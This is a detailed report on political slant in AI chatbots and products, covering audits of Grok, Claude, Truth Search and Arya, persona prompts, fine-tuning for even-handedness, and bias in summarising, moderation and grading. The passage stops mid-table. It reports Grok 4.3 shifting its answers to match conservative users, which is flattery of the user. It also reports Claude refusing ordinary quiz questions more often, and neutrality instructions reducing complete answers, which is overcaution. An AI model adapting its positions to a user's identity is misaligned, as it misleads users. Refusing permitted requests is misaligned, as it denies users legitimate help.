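Tests from 2026 place Grok 4.3 to the right of most competitors, but its answers depend on the user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems. In each, a scripted user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 4.3 adapted its position to conservative users but gave liberal users centrist answers, whereas Grok 3 had adapted to both.

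Timoneda reports that Grok's average position stayed flat between the two releases, so a test that measured only the average would have missed a change that liberal users could notice. Some builders moved between these releases without choosing to, because xAI began sending requests for Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 in May 2026. Those requests run with reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to them exactly.

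Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok, is evidence of what the model writes when nobody asks for its opinion. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier research that found both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. This resembles Grok's position in the chatbot comparisons.

Musk has continued to promote Grok's politics. He called Grok 4.20 "BASED" because it answered "no" when asked whether America is on stolen land, according to Attack of the Fanboy. An example chosen by the owner is weak evidence of how the model answers other questions. Published tests also go out of date quickly. xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and Grok 4.6 in August, and its documentation listed Grok 4.7 as the flagship by 21 September. A builder who uses Grok 4.7 can start with the results for Grok 4.3, but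 they can't replace a new test.

### Claude's refusals

A new version can also change how often a model answers political questions at all. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quiz items and always added context about the debate. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, refused far more often, even though the researchers repeated, up to five times, the instruction to choose. When it did choose, it sometimes said the choice was arbitrary and reflected no political opinion.

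Brookings suggests that Anthropic may have added safeguards. The researchers used the chat app, so a change in its system prompt could also have contributed. For people who want a chatbot to stay neutral, the refusals may be an improvement. But they could break a product that asks the model to choose one of four answers. A builder who counted only left- and right-leaning answers might also mistake the refusals for greater balance.

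Anthropic has reported political-bias assessments for each new model since Claude Sonnet 3.7, using pairs of requests from opposing perspectives. A builder can use those results to help decide what to examine, but can't tell from them whether a new version will still complete the builder's own forms.

### How well a fixed version protects a builder

Like OpenAI, xAI lets builders pin a dated version, which it says "will not be updated". But it recommends that most users choose a model name that switches to new versions automatically, so that they get new features. Someone building a voter guide should generally choose the dated version.

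xAI retired grok-4-0709, the Grok 4 version dated 9 July 2025, about ten months later. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* told builders that the old names would continue to work but would lead to Grok 4.3, so they did not need to change their code "to avoid breakage". That keeps an app running, but for a political product a failed request would be safer, though more annoying, because the error would alert an inattentive builder to the new model.

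Providers also give limited advance notice. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found notice periods of zero to six months in providers' policies. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider did not keep to the promised period. Facchini also repeated an audit of investment decisions in which a founder's university and other personal details varied. Of four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same access route. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Nothing about how the models are delivered suggests that political answers would be more stable than this non-political preference.

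The evidence that a dated version can itself change is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The average result fell from 1.176 to exactly zero, and the paper infers that OpenAI updated the model without announcing it. A fault in the experiment could also have produced exactly zero in all eight June runs, so the inference is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests.

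*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found a sudden change on 3 September 2024 in how several Claude and GPT models answered some election questions. These models had no web access, so new information online can't explain it. The researchers could not identify the cause. Since two companies' models changed on the same day, something in the study's own set-up might have caused it. A builder should treat a fixed version as much more stable than a model name that the company can redirect to a newer version, but still test it occasionally.

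### A comparison with numbers

Suppose the charity with the ballot app uses a dated version that its provider will soon retire. It has 40 political test questions, with the same system prompt and documents as the real app. It asks each question five times on the old version and five times on the replacement, for 200 replies per version. A reply that favours the left scores −1, a balanced one 0 and one that favours the right +1. The charity counts refusals separately so that a change like Claude's does not disappear into the average. (All the results below are invented.)

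The charity first has to measure how much the old version's replies vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the same version disagreed with itself on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. Here, suppose that scores for repeated replies to the same question have a standard deviation of 0.6. For two averages of n replies each, the margin that chance alone would exceed only one time in 20 is

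1.96 × √(2 × 0.6² ÷ n).

With 200 replies per version, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.72 ÷ 200), or 0.12. It is wider for individual topics because they have fewer replies.

| Topic | Questions | Old version | New version | Change | Chance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, spending and housing | 20 | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.40 | ±0.17 |
| Abortion and discrimination | 14 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.40 | ±0.20 |
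| Voting procedures | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | ±0.30 |
| All questions | 40 | −0.22 | −0.16 | +0.06 | ±0.12 |

The economic answers moved clearly to the right and the social answers clearly to the left, much as Grok's did in 2025. The overall score moved by only 0.06, well within the margin, so the charity would miss both shifts and approve the new version if it looked only at the last row. The charity should choose its topic groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could find a group that appears to have changed only by chance.

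Five runs are too few to judge individual questions. The margin for one question is 1.96 × √(0.72 ÷ 5), or 0.74, and about two of the 40 questions would exceed it even if the versions were identical. For about a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift, the charity needs roughly 16 × 0.6² ÷ shift² replies per version. That is 36 runs for a shift of 0.40 on one question, and 576 replies, or 15 runs of the 40 questions, for a shift of 0.10 in the overall average.

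At the prices xAI gave for Grok 4.3, 600 prompts of 500 tokens with 300-token replies would cost about 80 cents, not counting any extra reasoning. Labelling the replies takes more effort, because a person should check a sample from each version. The same judge model should score both versions with the same instructions. If the charity changes its judge between updates, the scores could show a political shift that didn't happen.

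The charity should also spread the runs over several days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that every chatbot's ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. For presidential actions, the extra difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points. Those chatbots could search the web, so some of the variation may have come from the news. Users of a product with search will get that variation too, but if the product has no search, a large difference between days is a reason to suspect that the provider changed something.

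If the charity finds an unwanted shift, it can revise its prompt and test again, or keep using the old version until the retirement date while it tries another provider. It needs to collect the old version's replies before that date. If it had waited until after 15 May 2026 to compare grok-4-0709 with Grok 4.3, requests to both names would have gone to Grok 4.3, and the charity would probably have found no change.

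## Truth Search, Arya and the models beneath them

Builders sometimes change a model's politics on purpose, using the parts of the product they control. Two conservative social networks have tried this with their chatbots. Donald Trump's Truth Social launched Truth Search in 2025, and Gab offers Arya. Brookings gave both the two quizzes it gave Grok. Truth Search cited conservative outlets but chose left-leaning answers. Arya chose the most conservative answers of the seven chatbots, but in a later Washington Post test it wrote mostly left-leaning arguments.

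### Conservative sources, left-leaning answers

Truth Search relies on Perplexity, a service that searches the web and has a language model write an answer with citations. Whatever the question, Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, which leaned conservative. It still scored left of centre on both axes of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz classed it as "outsider left".

Genetic Literacy Project's *Truth Social rolled out an AI Chatbot* (2025) gives a simpler example of the same mismatch. Its writer asked Truth Search how to deal with media bias, and the chatbot recommended reading outlets from both the left and the right. Four of the five sources it cited for this advice were Fox News articles, and the fifth was a 400-page report from the US health department on treatment for children's gender issues.

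Brookings saw little sign that Truth Social had fine-tuned the model, and suggested that the answers stayed liberal because Perplexity draws on a diverse range of sources. But the sources Truth Search cited were not diverse, so source diversity can't be the whole explanation.

The kind of question probably matters more. Answering a quiz item such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" requires a preference, which a news article rarely supplies, so the model has to choose using what it learned in training. Many of the articles were also irrelevant. When Brookings asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, Truth Search cited one article on public broadcasting and others on education, Trump at the United Nations, the House committee on the January 6th attack and the Chinese Communist Party. Irrelevant articles give a model no reason to change its answer, even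 when the outlet is conservative.

The model may also have read more pages than it cited. Brookings could see only the citations, so it couldn't check whether Truth Social had restricted the search itself or just the list of citations.

Sources can still affect a product's politics. If a user asks what happened at a rally yesterday, the model's training data won't cover it, and an answer based on one side's reports will probably leave out what those reports leave out. A quiz about values is a poor test for this. A better test would be to ask the same factual questions about recent events twice, first with a conservative list of outlets and then with a liberal one, and compare what the answers include.

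### Arya's two sets of results

Arya's quiz results looked like a success for its builder. It gave conservative answers to almost every question, and Pew's quiz classed it as a "faith and flag conservative", the quiz's furthest-right type. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't answer.

Arya's answers were also unstable. On 34 of 80 questions (42.5%), it didn't give the same answer on all three tries. Some of these differences may have been small, such as "agree" on one try and "strongly agree" on the next. The final scores don't show this variation because they count only the most frequent answer, so a user who asks once may get a different answer from the one scored.

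Arya also misspelled words and jumbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly" or "ly agreeStrong". The fault may have been in Gab's app, because chatbots send their replies to the screen in fragments, and the jumbled options look like the right fragments in the wrong order. Clumsy fine-tuning could also be the cause.

The Washington Post got a very different result in June 2026, when Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The ratio is imprecise because the sample was small. Of Arya's 30 answers, 15 were exclusively left-leaning, so if the ratio compares one-sided answers, only one or so can have been exclusively right-leaning, and one more would have roughly halved the ratio. Most of the remaining answers presumably gave both sides. The result is still poor for a model that Gab says it built with "conservative principles".

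Gab doesn't appear to have disclosed which model Arya runs on. Blue Square Alliance, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that there is no public information about how Gab trained or fine-tuned its AI. So Arya may be a mainstream open-weight model with a conservative prompt, a heavily retrained one, or something else. Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, boasted in a promotional email that no other model lands reliably on the right of the Political Compass. The Brookings results support his claim that Arya lands on the right, but give less support to his claim that it does so reliably.

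The two tests reached the model in different ways. Brookings used the paid version of Arya and typed its questions into a chat window. The Post used an API and supplied its own system prompt. If Gab gives Arya its politics through the chat app's prompt, the Post may have tested a model without most of the conservative instructions. Grok's business version similarly gave the New York Times much more neutral answers than the chatbot on X did. This explanation fails if Gab adds the same instructions to API requests, and outsiders can't see whether it does.

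The format may matter just as much. When a test asks only for an answer like "strongly agree", a model can learn to pick the conservative option without getting any better at arguing for it. To write an argument, it has to draw on everything it has read about the topic. The Post also told the models not to write in the first person, which leaves less room for a character with opinions. The 30-word limit may also have had an effect, but *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique that repeated the test with longer answers, covered only GPT-5.5 and Claude.

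Finally, the tests were most of a year apart, and Gab could have replaced the underlying model in between. Anyone with access to both the app and the API could distinguish between these explanations in an afternoon by running both sets of questions through each. Until someone does, neither result reliably predicts what Arya will write.

### Twelve personas on seven models

Brookings attributes Arya's quiz results to fine-tuning, but a system prompt alone can produce results like these. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) replaced the system prompts of seven models with personas, which describe a character for the model to adopt. Each persona was 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model directly ("You believe ..."). The hardline authoritarian persona, for instance, begins "Order sanctified, control as salvation".

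The 12 personas were economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian, each at three strengths. Every model answered 70 quiz statements ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for 63,700 answers in all. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3.

The persona accounted for 88% of the variance in economic scores, and the choice of model for 2.5%. On social questions the figures were 93% and 0.7%. An invented example shows how to read such numbers. Suppose one model scores 80 with a left-wing persona and 20 with a right-wing one, and another scores 76 and 16. The persona puts each score 30 points above or below the overall average, and the model puts it 2 points above or below. The persona's share of the variance is

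30² ÷ (30² + 2²) = 99.6%.

If milder personas moved each model by only 4 points, that share would fall to 50%, even though the two models themselves hadn't changed. So the 88% partly reflects the researchers' choice of extreme characters, as they acknowledge. Sakhawat's team kept the persona fixed, varied the wording of the questionnaire, and attributed more than 90% of the variance to the model. A builder can't conclude from these percentages that the choice of model is unimportant.

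Bućan and colleagues found that all seven models followed the hardline authoritarian persona. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the models averaged about 56 without a persona and about 6 with this one. When DeepSeek was also given permission to refuse, it refused only 5 of 420 questions.

The models moved 52 points to the right under the strongest right-wing economic persona and 38 points to the left under the strongest left-wing one. But they ended up slightly closer to the left-wing extreme, about 8 points away compared with 11 for the right-wing one. Six of the seven had started on the economic left, so they had less room to move left, as in the Amsterdam experiment.

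Stronger wording didn't always shift the answers further. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers as a "revolutionary" than as the next milder persona. Bućan and colleagues mention trained safeguards as a possible reason, but a strangely written prompt could have had the same effect.

Builders may have more trouble with mixtures of views. In a follow-up, the researchers wrote personas that combined an economic position with a social one. All seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the usual combinations, left-progressive and right-traditional, than to left-traditional and right-progressive. In another follow-up, a persona that favoured capitalism and strong government without mentioning tradition moved every model to the traditional side. A newspaper whose readers want higher welfare spending and traditional family policy might therefore find its chatbot drifting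 towards one of the usual combinations. Some of this may come from the quiz, because its statements may link the economic and social axes.

The main drawback of a persona is that the model gives fewer neutral answers. Without one, the models chose "neutral" 38% of the time, compared with 2% under the revolutionary persona and less than 1% under the social extremes. The builder of a partisan chatbot may want this, but it could also happen in a product whose prompt describes a character for some other reason and incidentally gives it political views.

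The models in this study never wrote an argument, so the study doesn't show whether a persona changes open answers as much as quiz answers. Arya's two sets of results are a reason to doubt that it does.

### Asking for neutrality

Most builders want to reduce a model's slant rather than replace it with a different one. The Stanford and Dartmouth researchers who had Americans rate 24 models also told models to take a neutral stance. Harrison reports that people found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, were more inclined to trust them, and were more willing to consider using the model that wrote them. On the death penalty, a Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments from both sides and ended with a statement that the states remain divided.

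The short instruction worked well, but the neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so readers may have rated them higher for their tone as well as their content. An answer can sound careful and still give one side weaker arguments. Hall, one of the researchers, also warns that some facts and principles may need to take priority over how slanted an answer seems. If a model starts treating a settled question as open, it becomes less accurate, even if its ratings improve.

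Models can also become less useful. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built a test from 50 pairs of subjects with opposite political associations, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They used matching requests to ask models to praise and criticise both members of each pair. One score measures whether the two answers treat their subjects alike in tone and framing. The other measures how directly and fully each answer does what the user asked.

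They ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's own chat app. The instructions raised the score for even treatment from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered the helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many complete answers became partial ones. The average of the two scores hardly changed.

Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on the product. A voter guide loses little if its chatbot won't write a paragraph praising a politician, but a debating practice tool for students loses most of its value.

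### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Fine-tuning is a deeper change than a prompt because it alters the model itself. Phan and colleagues used it to make a model equally fair and helpful to both political sides. They started with the roughly one thousand entries in Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model pick out the roughly 500 with a clear left and right side in American or Western politics. From these they made two sets of 500 prompts.

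One set of prompts contains requests for the model to explain how good or bad something is, such as a policy or politician associated with one side. An AI judge scores each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 5, and the researchers convert that score into a reward from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a full answer.

The other set has open requests of the form "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers in advance, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin. The judge compares the trained model's answer with both samples and places it on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. It also rates the answer's helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two results:

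| Position of the answer | Unusable | Sits on the fence | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (3) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Mild slant (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong slant (1 or 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the training method makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A helpful answer with a mild slant gets a higher reward than a balanced answer that avoids the subject, so hedging is not an easy way for the model to get a high reward.

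Phan and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, and tested it on the 50 pairs. They scored it with GPT-5.5, a different judge from the one used in training.

| Model | Even treatment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
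| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

A small model trained on about 1,000 prompts beat every large commercial model in the comparison, and it stayed first when three other models judged. Its lead is probably somewhat inflated, because "Tell me how good" and "Tell me how bad" appear in both the training prompts and the test. The result on Anthropic's set of paired political requests is better evidence, because that set uses quite different wording. The model's score there rose from 82% to 98%, compared with 90% or 91% for the best of the commercial models.

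The training changed the tone of Qwen's answers and also moved its choices between American policy proposals towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5. The model still preferred mostly Democratic policies, about as much as Claude Opus 4.7 did. A product can treat both sides alike in its writing and still favour one when asked to choose between policies.

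The test pairs Bernie Sanders with Donald Trump, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Equal treatment is the right standard only if the two subjects in a pair deserve similar criticism, and people will disagree about whether they do. Phan and colleagues list "false balance" among the forms of manipulation their judge should look for, but a judge comparing two answers for symmetry may not detect it. Gemini's sample answers also define the midpoint in training, so the midpoint will be off-centre if Gemini's left-wing spin is stronger than its right-wing spin.

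After training, the model refused none of Anthropic's paired requests, down from 4% before, and it learned to give full answers when someone asks how bad a politician is. A builder might not want that in a product for schools. The published scores measure balance and helpfulness, not truth, so the builder would need to check separately whether the model still gets its facts right.

### Choosing which layer to change

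The evidence for the different layers comes from different models and tests, so the entries below are a guide to what a builder should check, not a ranking.

| What the builder changes | Effect in the tests | What remained or wasn't tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search sources | Truth Search cited conservative outlets | It still gave left-leaning quiz answers | Many citations had little to do with the question |
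| Political persona in the system prompt | Moved quiz answers a long way in every direction | Unusual mixtures of views were hard to reach, and nobody tested written arguments | Neutral answers almost disappeared |
| Instruction to be neutral | Readers saw less slant, and Claude treated the two sides more alike | Some difference in treatment remained | Claude gave fewer complete answers |
| Consistency training | Qwen became more even-handed and more helpful | It still preferred Democratic policies | It refused less, and its accuracy needs a separate check |

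A builder who wants balance should usually start with the system prompt, which is easy to change and undo. Tests for balance should use the kind of text the product will produce. If Gab had judged Arya by the Political Compass alone, it would have had no warning of the arguments the Post found.

Fine-tuning makes more sense when prompts keep failing on the product's own questions, or when the model refuses topics the product has to cover. It requires a model the builder can retrain. When a newer model comes out, the builder can reuse a prompt after retesting it, but fine-tuning doesn't carry over automatically.

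## Slant in summaries, moderation and grading

Many products use a model to summarize news, flag abusive posts or grade essays, without ever asking for its opinion. A model that gives left-leaning answers to questionnaires may not show a left-leaning slant in these tasks. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 models equal numbers of news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. According to an automatic classifier, ten of the models wrote summaries with more right-leaning than left-leaning content.

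### Thirteen models summarising the same news

The articles came from a collection of 181 news events, each covered by outlets from all three groups. Huang and her co-authors took each outlet's leaning from AllSides, a company that rates news publishers. For this test they used only events with the same number of articles from each group, and asked for a comprehensive summary without mentioning balance. They tested open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The number in each model's name below is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

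The researchers measured political leaning with a small language model that others had trained to sort news text into left, centre and right. If a summary drew evenly on its sources, the left, centre and right shares should each be about 33%.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3% | 7.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% |
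| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 37.4% | 6.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.3% | 4.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 45.6% | 5.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

Right-leaning content received more than its one-third share in all 13 models, and centrist content received far less. In eight models, left-leaning content also received more than a third, so both sides were overrepresented at the expense of the centre.

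The Gemma 3 summary results are the hardest to reconcile with questionnaires. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the same four models leaned left more consistently on the Political Compass as their size increased. In the summaries, the smallest model had the lowest right-leaning share and the largest had the highest.

The mismatch may arise partly because a model writing a summary selects from text that somebody else wrote, so the result can depend on which articles are longest or have the most quotable claims. Equal numbers of articles can still contain unequal numbers of words. The order of the articles made no significant difference in any of 195 statistical tests.

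The other possible reason is the classifier. The articles' leanings came from ratings of their publishers, while the summaries' leanings came from the classifier. If it seldom labels anything as centrist, the centre will seem to be missing even when a summary is balanced. A better baseline would be the classifier's own labels for the original articles. Differences between models are more trustworthy, since the same classifier labelled all their summaries of the same events. Gemma 3 27B's right-leaning share was 26 points higher than that of the smallest Qwen model.

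*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) measured slant differently and got a different direction. Researchers had GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models write neutral summaries of centre-leaning outlets' reports on 1,018 political events, then compared the summaries with left- and right-leaning coverage of the same events. With all four models, the better summaries were more like the left-leaning coverage. Gemini leaned right relative to the others and GPT slightly left, and the Washington Post ranked later versions the same way. But centre-leaning outlets may write more like left-leaning ones, in which case a faithful summary would too. A builder can't tell from the two studies which way to correct.

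Huang and colleagues tried four prompts meant to reduce bias, and the one with step-by-step guidelines gave the most consistent improvement. However, the prompts also tended to make summaries leave out more of the people and organisations named in the articles. The prompts barely changed how favourably the summaries described the people who remained.

### Swiss referendums

A model's stated positions can also be a poor guide to how it judges actual proposals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared eight leading models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, with their votes on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. For each referendum, the models saw the summary paragraph from the government's official booklet and had to answer yes or no.

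On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a centrist party, but on the referendums they agreed with The Centre more, by 22 points. All eight models moved away from the left between the questionnaire and the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (a correlation of −0.25). This last result is weak, because with eight models a correlation would have to be about 0.74 or more to be statistically significant.

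The two tests differed in prompt format as well as in how concrete the questions were. The questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against and allowed four answers, while the main referendum prompts included only the summary and allowed two. Some models may also have learned the referendum results in training. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 47 of 48 votes, and a model that has memorized results will appear to agree with whichever parties usually win.

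Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. A left/right score would not show this tendency to reject proposals from both sides. In a product that assesses policy proposals, such a model would appear biased against whichever side proposed more changes.

### Partisan training text and moderation

The best-known experiment on moderation, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), predates most products built on chat models. The researchers gave four copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, extra pre-training, one each on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They then trained every copy on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation, so that only the partisan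 text differed.

Accuracy at detecting hate speech varied little across the four copies, from 88.3% to 88.8%, compared with 88.7% for the original model. Misinformation detection varied more, with scores from 86.0% for the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit to 88.6% for the one trained on left-leaning news.

The overall figures did not show some differences between target groups. The left-leaning news copy scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the right-leaning Reddit copy. On hate speech against Christians, the right-leaning news copy scored 89.6 and the other three scored below 88. Feng and colleagues concluded that right-leaning models tend to be better at spotting hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. The figures for men only partly support this, since the right-leaning news copy scored highest and the right-leaning Reddit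 copy scored lowest.

In the misinformation test, the left-leaning copies were stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with those from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. The right-leaning copies did the reverse.

### Moderators with a political persona

Today a builder is more likely to write a prompt for a general chat model than to train a classifier. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how adding a character with political views to that prompt affects moderation. They had six models take the Political Compass Test under 200,000 invented character descriptions. For each model, they picked 400 descriptions that produced extreme scores and had the model moderate content as those characters.

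Adding a persona again changed accuracy very little. On 10,000 text posts, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.3% on average with a persona and 80.8% without one, and the two Llama models gained 0.3 and 1.3 points. The exception was a small model that judged memes, whose score fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

A moderation model's accuracy can stay about the same even when the posts it removes change. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5% of posts when given authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% when given libertarian-left ones, a difference of about 520 posts in 10,000. With the libertarian-left personas, it caught more of the hate speech (83.5% against 73.8%) but also flagged more harmless posts, so its accuracy barely changed.

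The partisan effect was much stronger on posts that attacked political groups. Civelli and colleagues used 688 such posts from Reddit that human annotators had labelled as abusive. The table shows the percentage that Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

| Target of the abuse | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
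| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With either kind of persona, the model was more likely to flag abuse of that persona's own side. Qwen 2.5 32B showed the same pattern, mostly with smaller gaps, but the smaller Llama model did not. Its left-wing personas flagged more abuse of every group, which suggests a lower threshold for removal rather than partisan loyalty.

The figures are safest to compare across a row, since the posts about Republicans may have been milder than those about right-wingers. Every post was abusive, so the test can't show whether the personas would also have removed ordinary criticism of their own side. Still, a partisan network that reuses its chatbot's system prompt to moderate comments could unintentionally make its moderation partisan too.

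*Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026) found smaller effects, using 13,320 posts about ten groups such as women, Muslims and Christians. Personas could move Gemma 3 12B's economic score on the Political Compass from −7.4 to +6.9. Yet across the eight models tested, changing the persona's ideology or wording shifted the average probability of a "hate" label by a standard deviation of at most about 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording the instructions shifted it by 0.06 to 0.10 for most models. The two moderation studies are compatible, because none of the ten groups was a party or a political camp, and an average over all ten can hide shifts in opposite directions.

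The choice of model mattered more than the persona. Without any persona, Qwen 3 4B caught 24% of the hate speech against Muslims and Gemma 3 27B caught 69%. Gemma also caught 96% of the hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, but about four in ten of the posts it flagged in that category weren't hateful. A builder wouldn't learn these error rates from the models' positions on the Political Compass.

Personas hurt performance more in a sentiment test, in which the same eight models judged whether 30 debate topics were worded positively or negatively towards their subject. Ideological personas cut accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, while a centrist persona cut it by about 3. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas all did similar harm, so the drop seems to come from giving a model any strong political role. The test had too few topics to read much into the small differences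 between ideologies.

### A two-point difference at a million posts a day

In an invented example, a moderation service handles one million posts a day, of which 100,000 express left-wing views and 100,000 express right-wing views. One provider's model removes 3% of each group. Another provider's model removes 3% of the left-wing posts and 5% of the right-wing posts.

The second model removes 2,000 more right-wing posts a day (0.02 × 100,000), or 730,000 a year. Someone who writes ten such posts a week would lose about 26 a year instead of 16.

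The service could easily miss this. Even if all 2,000 extra removals are mistakes, they are only 0.2% of the day's posts. If the first model is right about 95.0% of all posts and the second does equally well on everything else, the second would be right about 94.8%. If the second model also handled 3,000 more spam posts correctly, its accuracy would be 95.1%, and a team that looked only at accuracy would choose it.

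The extra removals could also be correct. Right-wing posts may have broken the rules more often that month, or the second model may have caught abuse that the first one missed. A product team can't tell these cases from political slant using removal rates from live traffic, because posts from the two sides differ in more than their politics.

### Grading a text by its author

When a model grades text, what it is told about the writer may also bias its score. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from vaccination to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, from 0 to 100%. The researchers collected 192,000 ratings under ten conditions, which included giving no information about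 the author and describing the author as "a person", "a person from China" or another model, identified by name.

When the prompt didn't mention an author, average agreement was above 90% regardless of which model wrote the statements and which model rated them. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered all four models' ratings. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.18 points overall and 24.43 points on international politics. On that topic, Grok 2's fell by 14.22 points and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's fell by 4.51, which was not statistically significant.

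The models seem to have marked statements down for not fitting the views they associated with the author's country. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare similarly dropped from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale too suggest that this kind of mismatch explains the lower scores, and consider it more likely than hostility to Chinese people. It also fits an exception on the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author.

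In the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale concludes that "there is no LLM war of ideologies". High agreement is weak support for that, because the models were rating statements that they or similar models had written, and these tended to be moderate. On Taiwan's sovereignty, where the statements differed more, DeepSeek agreed 92% with its own statements and only 56% with Grok 2's, even when no author was named.

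The experiment measured agreement, but teachers usually grade for quality, so the size of the effect on real essays is uncertain. A grading product can still easily remove names, nationalities and party memberships before it sends the text to the model. When the author's identity is relevant, the University of Zurich recommends running the same prompt with and without it and comparing the results.

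### Testing with matched inputs

A builder has to measure a product's slant on the product's own task, because it can't be worked out from a questionnaire score. The most direct way is with pairs of inputs that differ only in political side. For a moderation service, one post might read "Anyone who votes Republican is an idiot" and the other "Anyone who votes Democrat is an idiot". The service should make the same decision on both.

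Some posts are no longer equivalent once the parties are swapped. A claim about one party's voting record may be true while the same claim about the other party is false, so a model may be right to treat the two differently. People from both sides should check the pairs and discard any that aren't equivalent.

Suppose the service tests the second model from the earlier example on 1,000 pairs, with these invented results.

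| Decision | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Removes both posts | 20 |
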